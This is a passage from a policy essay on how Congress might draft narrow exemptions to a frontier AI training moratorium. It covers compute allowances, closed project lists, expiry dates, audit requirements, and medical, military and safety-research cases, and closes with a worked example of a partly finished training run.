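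6. Modification rule. A developer loses its exemption if it exceeds its share, changes the project's purpose, or uses the model to build another one. It may abandon a listed run and start a safer one with whatever remains of its share.
7. Outside approval. Nobody with a financial interest in a frontier developer may sit on the panel, and neither may anyone from an agency that sponsors an exempt project. The panel publishes its reasons and the computing each project uses. An application fails if the panel doesn't approve it within 30 days.

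### Who gets on the list

Setting the cut-off at the announcement prevents a rush to start runs before the moratorium, and it also disqualifies nearly every ordinary training run. Suppose Congress takes six months to pass the bill. A run of 10^26 operations takes 29 days on the 100,000 chips in the earlier examples, so any such run still under way when the moratorium began would have started too late to qualify. Only runs lasting more than six months could need the exemption and qualify for it. On those chips, that means more than about 6 × 10^26 operations, so the exemption could cover only the few largest runs.

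Developers that had started a training run in good faith while the bill was pending would oppose this cut-off, as would legislators who object to giving legal force to a press conference.

A closed list of exempt projects stops officials from granting exemptions one at a time as favours. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington naval treaty included a table naming the ships to be scrapped. AI projects are harder to identify than ships, so each entry would need to give the amount of computing planned, the site and a fingerprint of the model's latest saved copy.

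If members of Congress wrote the list of exempt projects themselves, each could ask to include one from their home state or district. Congress had this problem when it wanted to close military bases, so it had an independent commission propose a list that lawmakers could reject only as a whole. Members with a project to protect would oppose using the same procedure here. Its main drawback is that if a pandemic began in the second month of the moratorium, nobody could add a vaccine project without a new law.

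### How much computing the projects share

If the allowance starts at A operations and each quarter's amount is a fraction k of the one before, then however often Congress renews the exemptions,

total exempt computing < A ÷ (1 − k).

If the exempt projects' shared allowance started at 2 × 10^25 operations and halved every quarter, they could never use more than 4 × 10^25 in total, or about twelve days on the 100,000 chips. If the allowance instead fell by 14 per cent a quarter, the total could approach 1.4 × 10^26.

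Better training methods offset some or all of the reduction. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they improve by a factor of about 1.32 each quarter. An allowance that shrank by less than 24 per cent a quarter would therefore grow in practice, even as the legal figure fell. Even if the allowance halves each quarter, efficiency gains raise the effective limit on the total from 4 × 10^25 to about 5.8 × 10^25.

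When exempted projects share one fixed allowance, a refused company has a reason to show the panel why its rival's request is weak. Without a fixed total, it gains most by asking for its own exemption, much as Britain and the United States won four ships between them after Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*. But under a shared allowance, a company might also attack a good safety project merely because it uses up the allowance, or three applicants might quietly agree to split the total and not challenge one another's requests. Researchers with slow projects would oppose the halving, since everyone would have only 2.5 × 10^24 operations left to share by the last quarter of the first year.

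### When an exemption ends

Finke considers giving a whole international agreement a fixed time limit, followed by a vote on whether to renew it. Everyone can tell when the date has arrived, and many treaties have worked this way. But if the vote fails, the limits on AI lapse. The model clause puts the time limit only on the exemptions, so if Congress deadlocked, the exemptions would expire and the moratorium would stay in force.

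Finke also expects lobbyists to organise around an expiry date. If all exemptions expired on the same date, every holder would lobby Congress at once. Separate dates would spread the lobbying out, but Congress might then renew each small exemption without much attention. A single date seems better if the projects share an allowance, because members can compare them. Congress often acts late, however, so a hospital or laboratory could still lose a worthwhile project because its renewal was delayed, and exempt companies would push that argument hard.

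Under the modification rule, inspectors would count all computing since the cut-off date, including any used to write training text for other models. The rule also keeps an exempt model out of AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares a cap on the share of computing used to improve AI with a rule that lets companies use only older models for AI research. elifland and romeo narrowly prefer the cap, but they would combine the two if politics allowed, because the cap slows progress at once and the other rule has longer-lasting benefits. An exempt project under the model clauses would face a version of both.

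Developers would oppose the research ban most, since their own engineers are among the heaviest users of a new model. The ban would also hinder safety work, because staff could not use the newest model to look for flaws in older ones.

### Who approves and who checks

*LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) describes five choices lawmakers face when they design an exemption process: whether the applicant must produce evidence, who rules on it, how long the exemption lasts, whether the test is a formula or a judgement, and whether the exemption applies automatically. The comments concern California's policy on frontier AI, where a lenient choice might only let a company skip some paperwork. They recommend exemptions partly because exemptions can ease disputes about where to set a threshold.

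A moratorium needs the stricter choice on most of the five, but the test can't be a pure formula, because somebody has to judge whether anyone outside the company needs the result. Amodei wants the government to block models only through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland replies that disputed judgements seem unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor, though he would still rather the government made them than the companies. Publishing the reasons for each decision would at least let a company that was refused an exemption check whether its rival had met the same standard.

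Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Keeping anyone with a stake off the panel would answer this objection, but it would also exclude many of the people who best understand frontier training, because they work for the developers or own their shares. Companies would oppose publication as a threat to trade secrets, and agencies would oppose losing the power to exempt projects they sponsor.

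The panel also has to know how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on AI research requires audited records of chip use, since a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log each job with its chip-hours, model and data. They think their basic method is too easy to cheat, but they also think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

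In three months, 100,000 chips can perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations, so a 6 per cent error amounts to 1.9 × 10^25, nearly the whole first-quarter allowance for every project in the country. Exempt projects should therefore run on separate chips with an inspector on site, even though this would cost more.

### The exemption power in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives officials much more freedom. Its Article IV lets the coalition's technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and whatever else its Director-General considers safe. Some exempted runs could exceed the usual limit of 10^24 operations, provided the body oversaw them. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could get a presumption of approval.

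The draft has serious safeguards. The United States and China could each veto an exception, so neither could exempt its own project over the other's objection. Together they would appoint the Director-General and could recall him or her. The technical body could ask for saved copies of a monitored model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

But the article doesn't limit the number, size or duration of exceptions. The thirty-day deadline for emergency changes to the computing limits doesn't apply to them. An exception also stands unless vetoed by a member of the Council, the group of governments that runs the coalition, whereas the Council's own decisions need every member's agreement.

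Giving each country a veto protects it from cheating by the other, but does little if both want exemptions. American officials could approve a large Chinese medical run and expect China to return the favor a month later. Other countries on the Council might object, but under the draft it starts with only two members.

The coalition could reduce this risk by requiring written consent from every Council member, ending each exception after a fixed period and counting all exceptions towards one published total. Scher and colleagues have a reason to allow more flexibility, because their agreement might last for decades and nobody can list every useful project that far ahead. The stricter rules suit a pause of a year or two better.

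### Letting companies keep serving customers

The AI Futures Project's plan for a full pause contains one very broad exemption, which lets companies keep serving outside customers. Auditors only have to recognise one permitted activity, rather than decide what kind of training each job involves. The companies keep their income, so they have less need to ask for other exemptions.

The group names stockpiled training data as a weakness of this plan. A friendly customer could also act as a front for the developer by paying for access to the model, having it write and grade millions of answers, and sending them back. The group's plan for a partial slowdown would forbid companies from buying AI-written data from outsiders or training on data from their customers.

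A moratorium could adopt both bans and also require developers to register fingerprints of their training data on the first day. For a year after the pause, developers could not train on AI-written text added since that registration. Companies that improve their products with customer feedback would oppose this, and inspectors would struggle to tell stockpiled training text from ordinary business records. The rule would also not cover text that a company had generated before the announcement.

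The group's partial slowdown would reserve at least 70 per cent of a company's computing for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. This is looser than a moratorium, but its rules for safety research would suit one.

### Safety research

If nobody learns how to control AI during a pause, the danger will be much the same when the pause ends. Research on controlling AI can't always use small models in place of large ones. But the AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, because most projects are probably a mixture of the two.

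One proposal is to check that companies publish the research they do with exempt computing, so a company that used it to improve its products would pay the whole cost and then share the results with every competitor. Companies would have to publish their results and code by default, with pre-approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any advance in capabilities was published.

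The group would begin with about 5 per cent of computing, a share small enough to tolerate even if companies used all of it for capabilities. Governments would raise the share only once the arrangement was producing useful safety work.

Publication also has drawbacks. A company may keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which makes the experiments less relevant to its real models. Foreign laboratories and people trying to get around a model's safeguards can also read whatever the company publishes.

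Publication also does not stop safety research from speeding up AI. In its modelling, the group assumes that the 25 per cent spent on safety advances capabilities as much as another 5 per cent spent on them directly, which would double the capability research in its plan.

Companies could run some of their safety research on chips that now serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing among customers, safety and capabilities. Moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in one version of the model, and from 25 to 14 per cent in another. These results depend on assumed numbers and apply to a developer whose capability research continues. Gan also finds little downside to committing computing to safety before anyone knows how well the safety methods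 work, unless the safety work itself advances capabilities.

A narrow clause would let researchers study existing models freely and do a small, specified amount of further training. They would have to publish the results before a company could use them in a product. Company safety teams would probably resist the publication rule, and some supporters of a pause would oppose any training.

### Medicine

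Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a one-year pause delayed such cures by six months, some patients who could have lived would die. Their families could fairly ask why the law made no exception.

Many medical researchers could manage with existing or smaller models, and a more capable model may not much shorten the years that new drugs spend in clinical trials. Fewer people therefore need an exemption than have a medical reason to want faster AI.

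Only a hospital, university or public health agency could apply for an exemption, and it would have to name the disease or task and show that existing models had failed at it. The exempt model could learn only from biological and medical data. It would lose the exemption if outside testers found that it could write general software or help with AI research. Specialists would also have to check whether it could help someone design a pathogen, since a model built to understand viruses might also be good at designing them.

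AI companies would object that general models are often better at medicine because they have also learned about many other subjects. If they are right, an exemption limited to specialized medical models would exclude the model most likely to find a cure. Widening the exemption to general models would allow almost any frontier training run that has a hospital as a partner.

### Military and intelligence projects

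Military officials have a good argument for an exemption when rivals continue training. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei estimates that American models were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones in late 2026. A government may want a stronger model to find flaws in its own networks before an enemy does.

The narrowest workable exemption would allow one project at one government site. The government could classify the project's purpose but would have to publish how much computing it used, and that computing would count against the same allowance as everyone else's. Inspectors would have security clearances but come from outside the military and intelligence agencies. The contractor could not take the model, training data or methods back to its commercial business.

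*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a joint frontier project run by the United States, its allies and companies at highly secure sites. The project would begin with a pilot, receive more money as it succeeded, and gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield was not writing about a pause, but the drafters of a moratorium could use the pilot as a model, though they would have to prevent the planned expansion.

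A moratorium could allow inspection of classified training runs. Article IV of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers training runs by governments as well as companies, and it does not name military work as an exception. Inspectors could examine classified training data on site, under supervision, but could not take it away. A government that refused access could lose permission for the run, though few military leaders would want to admit Chinese inspectors on those terms.

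Keeping a sealed copy of an unfinished model might make the exemption unnecessary, because training could resume from it later. Finke recommends that countries give four months' notice before leaving an agreement to limit AI. The run that is 40 per cent complete needs only 17 more days, so it could restart and finish well within that time. But the other country would worry that its rival was never more than 17 days from a stronger model, so both countries would probably want inspectors near the chips.

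### Firms that are behind

A smaller company can say it only wants to build what its competitors already sell. A freeze would protect the leaders just as grandfathering protected the owners of old power plants. Karpf's observation about who is winning also applies here, because a pause that stopped everyone would leave Anthropic in the lead.

Amodei says Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain size (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder, Anthropic's own framework would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research.

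Those limits make sense for audits and disclosure, but a moratorium that copied them would exempt a company with $400 million in revenue and $900 million to spend on research. At the earlier price of about $210 million for 10^26 operations, that company could buy more than 4 × 10^26 operations, enough for several frontier runs. A larger company could invest in it and later license the result.

A safer clause would make the exemption depend on what the company's model can do, not on the company's size. The company would have to stop training once outside testers found that a saved copy of the model matched the weakest frontier model on sale when the pause was announced. This would still leave more companies able to build dangerous models when the pause ended, and more places from which someone could steal one. The exempt training would also use up much of the shared allowance.

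Lawmakers might do better to give smaller firms no training exemption. These firms can already train models with up to 10^25 operations, and better methods will make those models stronger each year. The law could also require the leading firms to sell access to their models on equal terms. This would not satisfy investors in the smaller firms, who are paying for a chance to overtake the leaders.

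### A company 40 per cent through its run

Suppose a serious accident persuades Congress to pass the moratorium within a week of its announcement. A company has completed 4 × 10^25 of the 10^26 operations planned for a training run and asks to finish. It says that a hospital group will use the model to look for cancer drugs, and that its own safety team needs to study how the model behaves. Three other projects have applied for exemptions.

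| Clause | The company's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | Its logs show that the run began 12 days ago, before the announcement | Qualifies |
| Closed list | It offers a medical reason and a safety reason | Only the safety reason succeeds |
| Shrinking allowance | It wants 6 × 10^25 operations, and everyone together may use 2 × 10^25 | Cannot finish |
| Shared allowance | The panel divides the quarter equally among four projects | Receives 5 × 10^24 |
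| Expiry date | It needs about 35 hours of training and then several months of tests | Has six months |
| Modification rule | It wants its engineers to use the model in their work | May not |
| Outside approval | It asks to withhold the model's design | The panel agrees but publishes the test results |

The medical request fails because the company is training a general model and the hospital group has not tried the models already on sale. The safety request is better because an unfinished copy is hard to study and the company's share is enough to make it usable. The company asked for more computing than the law allows all exempt projects combined to ever use, so the panel need not argue about whether its plan was honest.

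The company may decline the offer, because it would have to publish research on a model that it could neither sell nor use to build the next one. It might prefer to keep the saved copy sealed until the moratorium ended, and the panel could then give the company's share to another project. Under ordinary grandfathering, the same company would finish the model in 17 days and sell it for the rest of the pause, while nobody else was allowed to match it.

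The panel could still make a mistake. The finished model might have found a drug that no existing model could find, or the smaller one might turn out to be dangerous after its 35 hours of training. The clauses limit the size of either mistake, but the panel can't use them to determine which one it is making.

### Trade-offs that drafting cannot remove

A closed list of exemptions stops officials from granting favours, but it also stops them from exempting work that nobody foresaw a need for. If lawmakers add an emergency exception for a pandemic or a war, companies will describe ordinary projects as emergency work. If they leave it out, officials facing a real emergency may break the law or ask Congress to suspend the whole moratorium. A small reserve for emergencies might help, but somebody would have to decide when to use it.

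More openness makes the panel easier to trust but reveals more to foreign laboratories and criminals. Keeping safety tests secret would protect dangerous details, but outsiders could not tell whether a company had used the exemption to improve its products. Auditors can review information withheld from the public, but everyone else then has to rely on the auditors.

Congress cannot bind its successors. A later majority could raise the allowance, reopen the list or repeal the expiry date, whatever the first law said about renewals. The clauses would force it to make these changes by an open vote. Winning that vote would be harder for the industry than persuading an official, but quite possible given how much money it has.

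An exemption narrow enough to protect the pause may not win the votes it was meant to attract. A company that wanted to use 6 × 10^25 operations would not drop its opposition in exchange for permission to use a twelfth of that, particularly if it couldn't sell the result. Hospitals and safety researchers might support the law in return for their exemptions, but they have fewer lobbyists. Lawmakers who needed the company's support would have to offer an exemption that let it get much closer to a finished model.
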